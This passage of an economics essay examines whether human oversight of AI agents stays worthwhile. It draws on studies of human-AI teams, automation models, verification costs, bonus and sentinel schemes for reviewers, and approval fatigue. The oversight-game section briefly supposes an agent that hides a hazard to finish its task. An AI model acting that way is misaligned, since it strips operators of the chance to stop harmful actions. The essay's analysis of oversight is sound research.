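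So it may be better to divide the cases between people and the AI than to combine their opinions on each one. For one common finding, Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, counting a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If it costs enough, people should handle about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. As in the 1,000-action example, the amount of human work worth paying for depends on the cost of an error.

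In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the labour economist David Autor and James Manyika of Google draw a more hopeful lesson from this experiment. They blame the tool's design. It gave radiologists a verdict they couldn't question, and it couldn't take in the histories and conversations they rely on. (They also write that the radiologists' accuracy "declined", but the study found no average change.) A system that could explain its uncertainty might well help radiologists see which of its evidence was new to them. But a system that could read the histories would also take over the part of the job in which the radiologists had an advantage. Agarwal and colleagues say logistics and privacy law were the obstacles to training AI on such records, and neither permanently limits what software can interpret.

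Even with the histories, the advantage of combining the radiologists' judgement with the AI's was modest. A statistically ideal combination would have outperformed 86% of radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. That improvement might save lives across a national health service, but it could also disappear with the next model. The classifier in this experiment was already several generations old in 2026.

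### When both see the same facts

Even without extra information, a person can sometimes improve an AI's decision because the person and the AI make different mistakes. The largest body of evidence on this comes from experiments that compare a person alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers compare tests with different scoring. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

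The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better when working alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. When classifying pictures of birds in the same set, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, so it mattered a great deal whether that person could tell good advice from bad.

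These were mostly older systems, and the average loss wasn't constant over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. The loss reappears with newer evidence in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating sequel from the same research team. It puts the human-AI teams' gain over people alone at 0.53, and their loss against the better of the person or the AI working alone at 0.35. The loss figure is based on only 171 results, compared with 1,955 for the gain. Most experiments on human-AI teams never measure how the AI does by itself, so an employer can't use them to decide whether to keep the person.

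In some studies, people and AI clearly did better together than the averages suggest. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly by themselves and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 71%. Together they did better than GPT-4o alone. The people who gained most drew out the model's reasoning and checked it for errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for some 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI systems made different errors, which tended to cancel out.

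Neither success depended on context hidden from the AI, so giving the AI direct access wouldn't remove the benefit, but making it more accurate might. Someone who is right 55% of the time can correct a partner who is right 71% of the time if she notices which answers look wrong. If the partner is right 99% of the time, she has to find the one wrong answer in a hundred without changing the 99 correct ones. GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026, so this experiment can't show whether people can still improve on the AI's answers.

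Chess gives some idea of what happens over a longer period. The whole position is visible and the aim is fixed, so nobody has private information about either. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted matches in which each player used a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their method, which relied on knowing which program to consult in each kind of position and when to make it look deeper.

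That skill was valuable because the programs had different weaknesses and people could recognise some of them. As the programs improved, a person who overruled one was increasingly likely to be wrong. Top-level correspondence chess players can still use engines and spend days on a move, and nearly all their games now end in draws. These results show little sign of the advantage the amateurs had in 2005, but they are an imperfect measure of what the humans add, because perfect play by both sides may always produce a draw.

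An overseer is in much the same position as these chess players once the agent has all her private information. She may still improve decisions for a few years because she makes different mistakes from the agent, but that advantage depends on the agent's remaining weaknesses. The comparison doesn't apply to every kind of oversight, because some overseers must also decide what goal to pursue, while a chess player's goal is already set.

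### Authority as a reason to find out

The judges and radiologists received their information in a report or on a screen. Many overseers have to look for it themselves, and they may not bother if somebody else makes the decision. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans base an argument for human authority on this problem. An AI system may make choices closer to what the organisation wants than an employee would. But the organisation may still do better to let the employee decide, because she then has a reason to learn about the options.

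Suppose, in another invented example, that a company needs a haulage firm. Half the time, its AI agent knows enough to choose well, and its choice is then worth 100 to the company and 10 to the regional manager. The manager could instead spend a day visiting the local firms, an effort equivalent to losing 10 for her. Half the time, she would learn enough to pick a firm that suits her own depot, which is worth 30 to her and 80 to the company. If neither knows enough, the choice is worth nothing to anyone.

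If the agent has the final say, the manager's visit matters only when she learns enough and the agent doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time. The visit is worth 7.5 to her and costs 10, so she doesn't go, and the company gets 50 on average. If she has the final say, she can act on whatever she finds and follow the agent's advice when she finds nothing. The visit is then worth 12.5 to her, so she goes, and the company's average rises to 65. Her choices are slightly selfish, but the company gains more from her information than it loses from her selfishness.

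A better agent can make the company worse off by removing the manager's reason to make the visit. If the agent has the final say but knows enough only 30% of the time, the manager still has reason to go, and the company gets 58 instead of 50. Athey, Bryan and Gans similarly find that an organisation may choose to invest less in the AI's reliability so that its staff make an effort.

The argument fails if direct access gives the agent the information that the manager would have gone to find. Suppose the haulage firms publish their delivery records, and the agent now knows enough 90% of the time. The company gets 90 if the agent decides and 85 if the manager does, so it should let the agent decide. With these figures, the agent becomes the better choice once it knows enough more than 80% of the time. The manager still knows things the agent doesn't, but the company gains less from that knowledge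 than it loses by letting her choose a firm for her own convenience.

The argument still holds where facts can be discovered only through effort that the company can't observe. A haulier's drivers may be about to quit without any database showing it, and a manager who doesn't care about the answer won't spend an afternoon in their canteen to find out. Giving her authority over the decision is one way to motivate her. But if the agent can confirm from photographs and location data that she made the visit, and can compare her report with later deliveries, the company can instead pay her for the information and let the agent decide.

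## Models of complementary tasks and the last human step

An overseer who knows nothing the agent doesn't may still perform a step that the rest of the process depends on. Economists have several models of what happens to such a step as machines take over the steps around it. The human step becomes more valuable in some models and disappears in others, mostly because they make different assumptions about how tasks fit together.

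### Each task goes to whoever does it more cheaply

Economists usually start from the task model of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Restrepo reviews in *Automation* (2023). In this model, making a product takes many tasks, and within a narrow task a machine is a perfect substitute for a person, as a welding robot is for a welder. Each task therefore goes to whichever costs less. A person's cost is her hourly wage divided by how much of the task she completes in an hour.

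The packaging clerk's check, at $4 a payment, can be one of these tasks. If software can do an equally good check for $3, the company gives the task to the software. The clerk loses work, which is the displacement effect. The company saves $1 a payment, which is the productivity effect, and it may use the saving to expand and hire people for other tasks. If the software cost $3.90, it would be what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a "so-so" technology, because the clerk would lose just as much work but the saving would create hardly any work elsewhere.

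The model allows for complementary tasks. One parameter, λ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and tasks are complements when λ is below 1. In that case, as automated tasks become cheaper, they take up a smaller share of costs, which leaves a larger share for labour. But Restrepo shows that the displacement effect is larger than this effect whatever the value of λ, so labour's share of revenue falls at firms that automate. Automating invoice coding affects who does the clerk's check only indirectly, through wages.

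### When task qualities multiply

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which one bad step can ruin a product even if everything else is perfect. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to the tasks within one person's job. Output, Y, is the product of the qualities of all n tasks:

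Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A worker has h hours to divide among the tasks. If she spends hₛ hours on task s, its quality is a × hₛ, where a is her productivity. The company can instead rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ for a fixed cost r.

An essay in the newsletter aleximas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the algebra. The worker does best to split her time evenly, so each task has quality ah/n and output is (ah/n)^n. When machines take over k of the tasks, she spreads the same hours over the other n − k, and output becomes

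θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Output is higher than before if θ is greater than the worker's old quality, ah/n, multiplied by ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k). In a job with ten tasks, a machine half as good as the worker can take over five of them without lowering output, because her other five tasks each get twice the time. If it takes over nine, it needs to be 77% as good as she was.

Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and three results follow from it. The invented job below has four tasks. Quality is scaled so that the worker starts at 1 on each task. The machine's quality is also 1, and using it costs 1.45 units of output per task.

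| Tasks automated | Quality of each human task | Output | Output minus machine cost | Extra output from 1% more of the worker's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.37 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | −0.35 | 0.04 |
| 4 | none | 1 | −4.80, plus the wage saved | 0 |

The value of automating a task depends on which others the machine already does. In the four-task example, the machine is equally good at every task, but the first one it takes over adds 1.37 to output, the second adds 1.63 and the third adds nothing. Many forecasts of job losses use exposure indices, which score each task separately and add up the scores. Gans and Goldfarb argue that these indices overstate displacement when tasks are complements.

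Companies also adopt automation in bundles. In this example, automating one task loses money (0.92 compared with 1), while automating two makes money (1.10). If the machine's quality rose gradually from 0.9, the company would automate nothing until quality reached about 0.99, then automate two tasks at once. An observer who saw no change for years could wrongly conclude that the machines weren't improving.

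Finally, labour income can rise under partial automation. Once machines do two of the tasks, a little extra time from the worker adds twice as much output as before, so the company has reason to pay more for it. The added output falls back to its original level when she has one task left, and to zero when she has none.

The focus mechanism also makes the worker harder to replace. She does her last task at quality 4, so a machine has to be four times as good as she originally was to match her, although the company may accept worse output to save her wage. The model probably exaggerates her protection, because it assumes that quality grows in proportion to time, without limit, and a clerk who is already right 95% of the time can't become four times better. People also don't put all the time they save into their remaining tasks. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found in a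 survey that generative AI let its users spend an extra 1.3 percentage points of their working time on leisure.

### Is a check an ordinary step?

Suppose the agent carries out nine steps to prepare each payment and gets each one right 99% of the time. The clerk then checks the payment with a quality of 0.95. If all ten qualities multiply, the result is 0.99⁹ × 0.95, or 0.868. The clerk is the bottleneck because hers is the weakest step. Replacing her with a machine check of quality 0.96 would raise the result to 0.877, so keeping her would lower output. But if she used the time freed by automation to check more carefully and reached 0.98, the result would be 0.895, and the company should keep her.

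Errors multiply roughly like this in some oversight work. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, had AI models review 300 synthetic company projects, each of which had to pass a series of gates such as procurement, legal and security reviews. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash met all the criteria in 94.98% of individual reviews, but it did so in all of a project's reviews for only 76.92% of projects. The projects averaged between five and six gates, so independent errors would have produced about 75%. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash met the criteria in 74.18% of individual reviews and in all reviews for 24.67% of projects. An ordinary rule-following program, given the same rules and neatly structured facts, met them in all 1,700 reviews. A company with well-organised records may therefore not need AI to replace this kind of reviewer.

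But the calculation treats the clerk's check as an ordinary step, so removing the check would raise the result to 0.914, which is higher than with either checker. That makes sense only if a check can introduce errors into payments but can't correct them.

A real check usually provides a second chance to catch errors. After the agent's nine steps, about 8.6% of payments are wrong. If the clerk finds and corrects three-quarters of them and leaves the good ones alone, 97.8% of payments come out right. She may be worth keeping even alongside a better machine check. If the machine catches 80% of the errors, 98.3% of payments come out right, and if she catches three-quarters of those it misses, the total rises to 99.6%. She adds nothing if she misses the same errors as the machine.

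Treating the check as a second chance also reverses how a better agent affects the check's value. Suppose the agent's nine steps improve from 99% to 99.9% each. If qualities multiply, the last step becomes slightly more valuable, because a mistake there spoils more good work. If the check is a second chance, it becomes less valuable, because it rescues 0.7 payments in every 100 instead of 6.5. A clerk who also wrongly changes one good payment in every 100 would go from clearly useful to slightly harmful.

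The O-ring model fits authorising, where nothing goes out without a signature, much better than it fits checking. Anyone who uses the model to defend human checking has to explain why the product can't exist without the check.

### Steps that go together

In many processes the order of the steps matters too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a sequence in which a person can do a step by hand or let AI do it and check the result. AI can also run several steps in a row, called a chain, while the person checks only the final output. If the output is wrong, the AI tries the whole chain again. If t is the time one check takes and q₁, q₂ and so on are the AI's chances of getting each step right, the expected human time for a chain is

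t / (q₁ × q₂ × …)

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps that would take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time by hand. The AI gets them right 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking its work on each step takes 25, 3.5 and 4 units. If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 35.4 units. If the AI does all three in a chain and the person checks only the last, the total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units.

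The AI takes over the middle step even though it fails at it 70% of the time and the person is much better at it. Doing the step by hand would break the chain, and it is less work for her to let the AI attempt the whole chain about four times and check each result. A human approval in the middle of an automated process likewise interrupts the process in addition to taking time itself, so approvals between steps are more vulnerable to removal than approvals at the end.

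A person can keep such a step through a long period of AI progress before the AI takes it over. Suppose the example has two steps, one easy for AI and one hard. The company uses no AI until a measure of AI quality reaches 0.5. From there to about 0.92, the AI does the easy step and the person still does the hard one exactly as before. Above 0.92, the company chains the two steps so that the AI does both, although it still gets the hard one right only about 40% of the time. The person who did the hard step would have had no warning from her own work, because the AI was still bad at it.

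These results depend on Demirer and colleagues' generous assumptions that the final check takes the same time however long the chain is and that it catches every failure. They note that their argument still works if longer chains take longer to check, as long as checking each added step takes less time than doing it separately. They don't consider a checker who misses errors, such as a clerk who sees only a finished payment and may not notice that the agent read the wrong contract six steps earlier. If verification is the scarce input, long chains become much less attractive.

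To test the model, Demirer and colleagues compared lists of the tasks in US occupations with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. Tasks that people give to AI tend to be next to each other in the workflow, and among similar tasks, those whose neighbours go to AI are more likely to go to AI too. A language model supplied the order of the tasks, which is a weakness, but the clustering also appears in 13,482 steps of business processes that practitioners had put in order. The data support clustering but don't show that human checks disappear, because they don't distinguish steps that a person checked from steps that nobody checked.

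Human steps can also depend on one another because people learn from doing them. In *Workflows and Automation* (2026), Philip Trammell considers groups of tasks in which doing one makes a worker better at the others. Automating the first few has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the tasks machines can't yet do. Automating the rest has a larger effect, since nobody needs the practice any more.

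The clerk, for example, might code invoices by hand every Friday because it helps her spot miscoded ones during the rest of the week. The company pays for this even though the agent could do the coding. Once the agent can check as well as she can, her checking and her Friday practice both lose their purpose. The tasks at AT&T's telephone switchboards also depended on each other, and *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) studies why AT&T took nearly a century to automate them.

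### Partial and full automation

In May 2026 Dario Amodei said optimistically that if AI does 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* considers when that is likely. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend more time on strategy, and better, cheaper service may attract more clients. But if the number of clients doesn't grow, the firm needs fewer lawyers.

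Whether workers lose their jobs depends on demand. The aleximas essay gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten, and customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs. If lower prices bring in enough new customers, the firm hires more. A company's demand for invoice approvals is closer to the first case, because suppliers don't send more invoices when approving them becomes cheap. Demand for approving agents' actions in general may be closer to the second, because cheap agents give people reason to attempt things they would never have paid a person to do.

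A company also gains most from automating the last task in a job. Suppose approving payments takes a tenth of a clerk's time and her salary is $100,000 a year. While she has nine other tasks, automating approval frees time worth $10,000. Once approval is all she does, automating it saves her whole salary, so the company can justify spending ten times as much on it, even though it is no easier to automate. A reader of the aleximas essay summed this up for office workers as "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". The incentive is weaker if several departments can share one clerk, because the company can then cut her hours without automating anything else.

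Partial automation can last even where full automation is possible. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which covers computer-vision tasks, separates tasks that a machine can't do completely from tasks that it could, but where leaving part of the work to a person is cheaper. If clerks' time on five unusual invoices a day costs $5,000 a year, a company won't spend $50,000 a year on software to handle them.

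Automating most cases doesn't always save work either. Canale points out that the cases left over may be the slow ones. If a team spends 100 hours on 100 reviews, and 60 of those hours go to the 20 hardest, an agent that handles the other 80 reviews saves at most 40 hours. If people then spend 25 hours checking the agent's reviews and 20 hours maintaining the agent, the team works 105 hours in total.

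Even when the human role survives, pay and employment can move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two occupations that both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks' remaining tasks needed more expertise, so fewer people could do the job, and wages rose by 39% while employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks were left with tasks almost anyone could do, so their wages fell by 13% while employment rose by 175%.

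Proofreaders, whose whole job is to check other people's work, followed the same pattern as accounting clerks. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) presents data showing that proofreaders' employment fell by more than a third between 2000 and 2018, while their pay rose faster than other workers'. The same could happen to overseers of AI if agents handle routine approvals and leave the disputes to people. Companies would then need fewer overseers and pay them more. But if agents also analyse the disputes and leave people only the final click, almost anyone could do the job, and it would pay poorly.

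### Does a human-only task always remain?

| Model | Must some task stay human? | What happens to human steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model | No, though new human tasks may appear | Each goes to a machine once the machine is cheaper |
| O-ring model (Gans and Goldfarb) | No | They gain value while the process needs them |
| Chained tasks (Demirer and colleagues) | Yes, a person checks the end of each chain | Steps between automated ones go together |
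| Learning spillovers (*Workflows and Automation*) | No | They last until machines can do the whole group |
| Expertise (Autor and Thompson) | Yes, every occupation has some | Pay depends on how expert the remaining tasks are |

Both models in which a human task always remains assume that it does. Demirer and colleagues require a person to verify the end of every chain, and Autor and Thompson give every occupation some simple tasks that no machine can do. These assumptions are reasonable for studying the next few years, but they aren't evidence that a human step will last.

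The O-ring model is easy to misread in the same way. *O-Ring Automation*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the paper's abstract and concludes that labour's share "is unlikely to collapse". But the result about rising labour income applies to partial automation. Gans writes more cautiously that wages become less predictable once full automation is credible, because the worker may be more valuable but the company also has a better alternative to her.

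Complementarity can even help to bring about full automation. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model machines that improve as they accumulate data, and show that these machines eventually take over every task, even when tasks are complements. The proof starts by assuming that automation stops for good at some point. Machines would still improve at the tasks they already do, so the human tasks would become the bottleneck and labour would become ever more expensive compared with capital. Eventually it would be cheaper to use a machine for the next task, however bad the machine was at it, which contradicts the assumption that automation had stopped.

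This may take a very long time. In one case that Farboodi and colleagues study, the human share of tasks shrinks as a power of time. If the share were inversely proportional to time, for instance, it would fall from 10% after ten years to 5% after twenty and 2.5% after forty, so an overseer could spend a whole career on the remaining tasks.

Labour income also needn't shrink when people do a smaller share of tasks. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), labour collapses at the limit of complete automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that income from work can survive before that limit if better tools and more capital raise the value of the remaining human work fast enough. For example, if the human share of tasks halves every decade while the value of each remaining task doubles, total labour income stays the same. However,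 that income could go to a few very well-paid people.

The proof in *Data-Driven Automation* assumes that a machine can do every task at least badly. The strongest candidate for a lasting human bottleneck is therefore a step that counts only when a person does it. Under Canale's three conditions for replacing a reviewer, the system needs the relevant information, good enough reviews, and the authority to act. Direct access can provide the information, and better models can improve the reviews. But if the law requires the signature of someone who can lose a licence, a machine's signature has no value, however good its review is. The O-ring result then applies in full, because every improvement elsewhere leaves more good work waiting for that person.

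However, a requirement for a human signature lasts only as long as the rule behind it. As the other steps get cheaper, the signature accounts for more of the cost and delay, so companies have more reason to ask for an exemption. They can also comply with far fewer people. The O-ring model doesn't fix how much work one signature covers, and a finance director who now signs for each large payment could instead sign an annual policy authorising the agent to make ten thousand of them.

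## Why reliable AI makes good oversight harder to obtain

A company that requires a human signature on its payments still has to get the signer to review them properly. This may become harder as agents improve, because checking gets more expensive relative to doing the work, the agent comes to know more than the signer, ordinary pay gives her little reason to look for rare errors, and she gradually loses the ability to find them.

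### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in an economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on the person who checks it:

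cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is her wage, S is her experience, and t is the time it takes to discover a mistake. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture-capital investment may take years. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, because somebody is responsible for the result until then.

Companies automate a task when automating it costs less than the human wage. They check the work when checking costs less than B, the most they will spend on it. These two conditions divide all work into four zones.

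| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. It is only a rough guide to danger, because the two shares may cover different tasks. If both shares are 60%, the gap is zero, but if only 40% of tasks are in both groups, a third of the automated work goes unchecked. Catalini and colleagues accept that the harm comes from this unchecked work rather than from the gap itself.

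The packaging clerk's check costs $4 per payment. Suppose the company would pay up to $6 per check. If its clerks become half as experienced but earn the same wage, each check will cost $8, and the payments will move into the Runaway Risk Zone even though the agent hasn't changed.

Catalini and colleagues describe two processes that could erode experience or its value. In one, which they call the Missing Junior Loop, automating routine work leaves fewer people who can check it later, because people become experts by doing that work. In their model, experience eventually equals the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If routine work falls from 40% of people's time to 10%, experience falls by three-quarters and verification costs four times as much, unless people spend the freed 30% on simulated practice. As evidence, they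 cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated where AI replaces people's work rather than assisting it.

The other process is the Codifier's Curse. When an expert corrects an AI system's work, her correction becomes training data for the next system. Refusing wouldn't protect her for long, because another expert would probably do the work for pay.

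Catalini and colleagues' central claim, that automation gets cheaper faster than verification, is closer to an assumption than a result, because computing power appears in their formula for the cost of automating but not in the one for verifying. They also take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and assume that people do less routine work as AI can do more of it. From these assumptions, they prove that the share of tasks AI can affordably do rises towards 100%, and that a loss of experience shrinks the share people can verify. The Codifier's Curse is an extension and not part of the core model.

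The main result also depends on the fixed wage. In another extension, experts' pay rises faster than their experience, so a more experienced checker costs more per check. Under that formula, losing experience would make checking cheaper, the opposite of the main result.

The model describes what happens if verification stays tied to human time, which is more likely in some fields than others. Catalini and colleagues point to mathematical proofs and protein structures, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI found it.

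### An agent that knows more than its supervisor

People used to supervise software partly because they knew things that it didn't. An agent that has read all the code, or inspected a shelf with its own sensors, knows things its supervisor doesn't. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a case in which both sides have private information. The human knows what she values, and the AI knows whether its proposed action is safe. The AI can act at once or ask first. If it asks, she can trust it or step in, but if it acts, she has no chance to stop it. An action in one round doesn't change the situation in later rounds, though both sides remember what they have learned.

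In Tong's example, a warehouse robot considers grabbing an item from a top shelf at high speed. On average, the grab is worth 430 points to the operator if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks 30% of such grabs are hazardous, so this one looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or 49 points, and she would approve it if the robot asked. The robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. Asking loses 100 points, and the robot expects her to approve the grab, so it doesn't ask.

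The failure disappears if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then knows from the question alone that there is a hazard, and she stops the grab.

With the same payoffs, the operator can get a better result from a less reliable robot than from the safer one. If 40% of the less reliable robot's grabs are hazardous, its average grab is worth −78, so she would step in whenever it asked. The robot therefore asks when it sees a hazard.

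| Share of grabs that are hazardous | Does she read a question as a warning? | Average result for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 49 |
| 40% | No | 218 |
| 30% | Yes | 271 |

Tong calls the region where this failure occurs a "slab" of avoidable harm. In the example, it covers every case where the operator puts the chance of a hazard at 34% or less and the robot estimates a more than 12% chance that she would want a hazardous grab stopped. A robot's good record makes her think a hazard is less likely, which moves her into this region.

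Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, so users learn very little from a request about whether the action is dangerous. If the agent asked only after finding a problem, each request would deserve much more attention. This is an argument for agents that ask rarely and only for a reason.

The operator may also learn over time. In nine out of ten hazardous grabs, the robot drops the item or topples the stack, so she will usually learn from one accident that the robot's proposals can be dangerous. The robot can teach her with less harm by asking even when it expects her to ignore the question, because in the next round she will take its question as a warning.

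Tong assumes that the robot and the operator want the same outcome, so the harm arises even when the agent is completely honest. A better protocol for asking would fix that harm, but it wouldn't help with an agent that hides a hazard to finish its task or one that fails to notice the broken bracket.

### Paying people to find rare errors

Even a supervisor who could find the agent's mistakes may not try. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative explains that vigilance takes effort, and that employers have to pay more for that vigilance as the AI becomes more reliable.

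Suppose checking a payment costs the clerk c in effort, the agent errs with probability p, and her effort catches an error with probability q. The company can't see whether she tried, so it pays her a bonus for each payment that turns out right. If she approves without looking, a payment is right with probability 1 − p. If she looks, the probability is 1 − p + pq. Her effort raises her chance of getting the bonus by only pq, so she will bother only if

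bonus ≥ c / (pq)

The table takes c as $1 and q as 0.8, and supposes that each error costs the company $50,000.

| Agent's error rate (p) | Smallest bonus that makes her look | Value of one check to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $12.50 | $4,000 |
| 0.01 | $125 | $400 |
| 0.001 | $1,250 | $40 |

In the last row, the company does better to give up on the check, even though it is worth $40 and takes only $1 of effort. The company would have to pay the $1,250 bonus on nearly every payment, since almost all of them would have been right anyway.

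Bastani and Cachon expect companies to respond by waiting to adopt better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Relying on AI alone is probably the most tempting option as AI gets better and cheaper.

The arithmetic depends on the clerk's pay never falling below zero. If the company could pay her $1.25 per payment and fine her $1,250 for every error that got through, she would have the same incentive to check, at a cost to the company of only about $1 per payment. Few clerks could afford the fine, but an insured company can bear such a penalty more easily, which is one argument for making firms liable.

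Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment scheme based only on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. Their result covers random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons with other reviewers. For a simple bonus per correct answer, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. For more complicated schemes, they prove only that a worker who is indifferent to risk must be paid at least a constant multiple of log(1/p). As p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, 1/p grows a hundredfold but log(1/p) only triples, so the proof doesn't rule out schemes much cheaper than the simple bonus.

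Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks, in which a company deliberately corrupts a small share of the AI's outputs and pays reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. Suppose one payment in 20 contains a planted error, and the clerk catches 80% of the planted errors she looks at and gets $25 for each. Checking a payment then earns her 0.05 × 0.8 × $25, or $1 on average, which just compensates her for the effort. A slightly higher bonus makes checking worthwhile whether the agent's own error rate is one in ten or one in a million, and the company pays little more than $1 per payment.

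Planted errors have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, or clerks will learn to look only for the planted ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing errors that the AI made in the past and people corrected. These are realistic, but the supply shrinks as the agent improves, and a new agent may fail in different ways. The company must also make sure that a planted error the clerk misses never reaches the bank. A company with a few thousand payments a month could probably manage these practical difficulties.

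Predictable weaknesses also make an agent easier to supervise, as the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative points out. Suppose an agent makes one error in 1,000 payments, but only on payments to new suppliers, which are 1% of the total. One in ten of those payments is then wrong, so a bonus of $12.50 is enough to motivate the clerk to check them, and the clerk can ignore the rest. An agent that made the same number of errors at random would be much harder to supervise.

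### Attention

People may become less vigilant for psychological reasons, even when their pay doesn't discourage vigilance. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, from the HBS AI Institute, describes a field experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported in 2022. In it, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software-engineering job. Some had no AI, and others had an AI that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate. They knew which kind they had. Recruiters with the 75% system outperformed those with the 85% one because they spent longer on each application and learned to correct for the system's weaknesses. Those with better AI worked faster and delegated more, which Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel".

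This experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because the two systems it compared were wrong in 15% and 25% of cases, which left many errors for an alert recruiter to fix. Someone who blindly follows a 99% accurate system is right 99% of the time, so inattention does less harm on average as AI improves. Inattention is still a serious problem where one rare error can do great damage.

Paying less attention to a better system can also be sensible. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects. If she judges the AI accurately, a better one always improves their joint performance, because she spends less time on each project and completes more of them. If she overrates it, she withdraws too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the joint result worse. Qi and Wang suggest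 correcting workers' beliefs, or charging them part of the AI's cost so that they take on fewer projects and put more effort into each. Showing a clerk last month's missed errors would be a simple way to correct her beliefs.

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic, and argue that the work of overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Users who face a stream of permission requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading them. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Because developers also train models on human feedback, Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which careless approvals teach the next system that such mistakes are acceptable.

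Proposed remedies include deliberate pauses at important moments and screens that help a person work out what the agent has been doing. Employers should also rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and give them ways to keep up their skills. Most of these measures take time, which raises the cost of checking, so an employer who already finds checking too expensive is unlikely to adopt them voluntarily. Sending reviewers fewer, more meaningful requests is therefore a more promising remedy than slowing the requests down.

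### Skill that fades without practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied several centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot them. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, notes that each of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 procedures.

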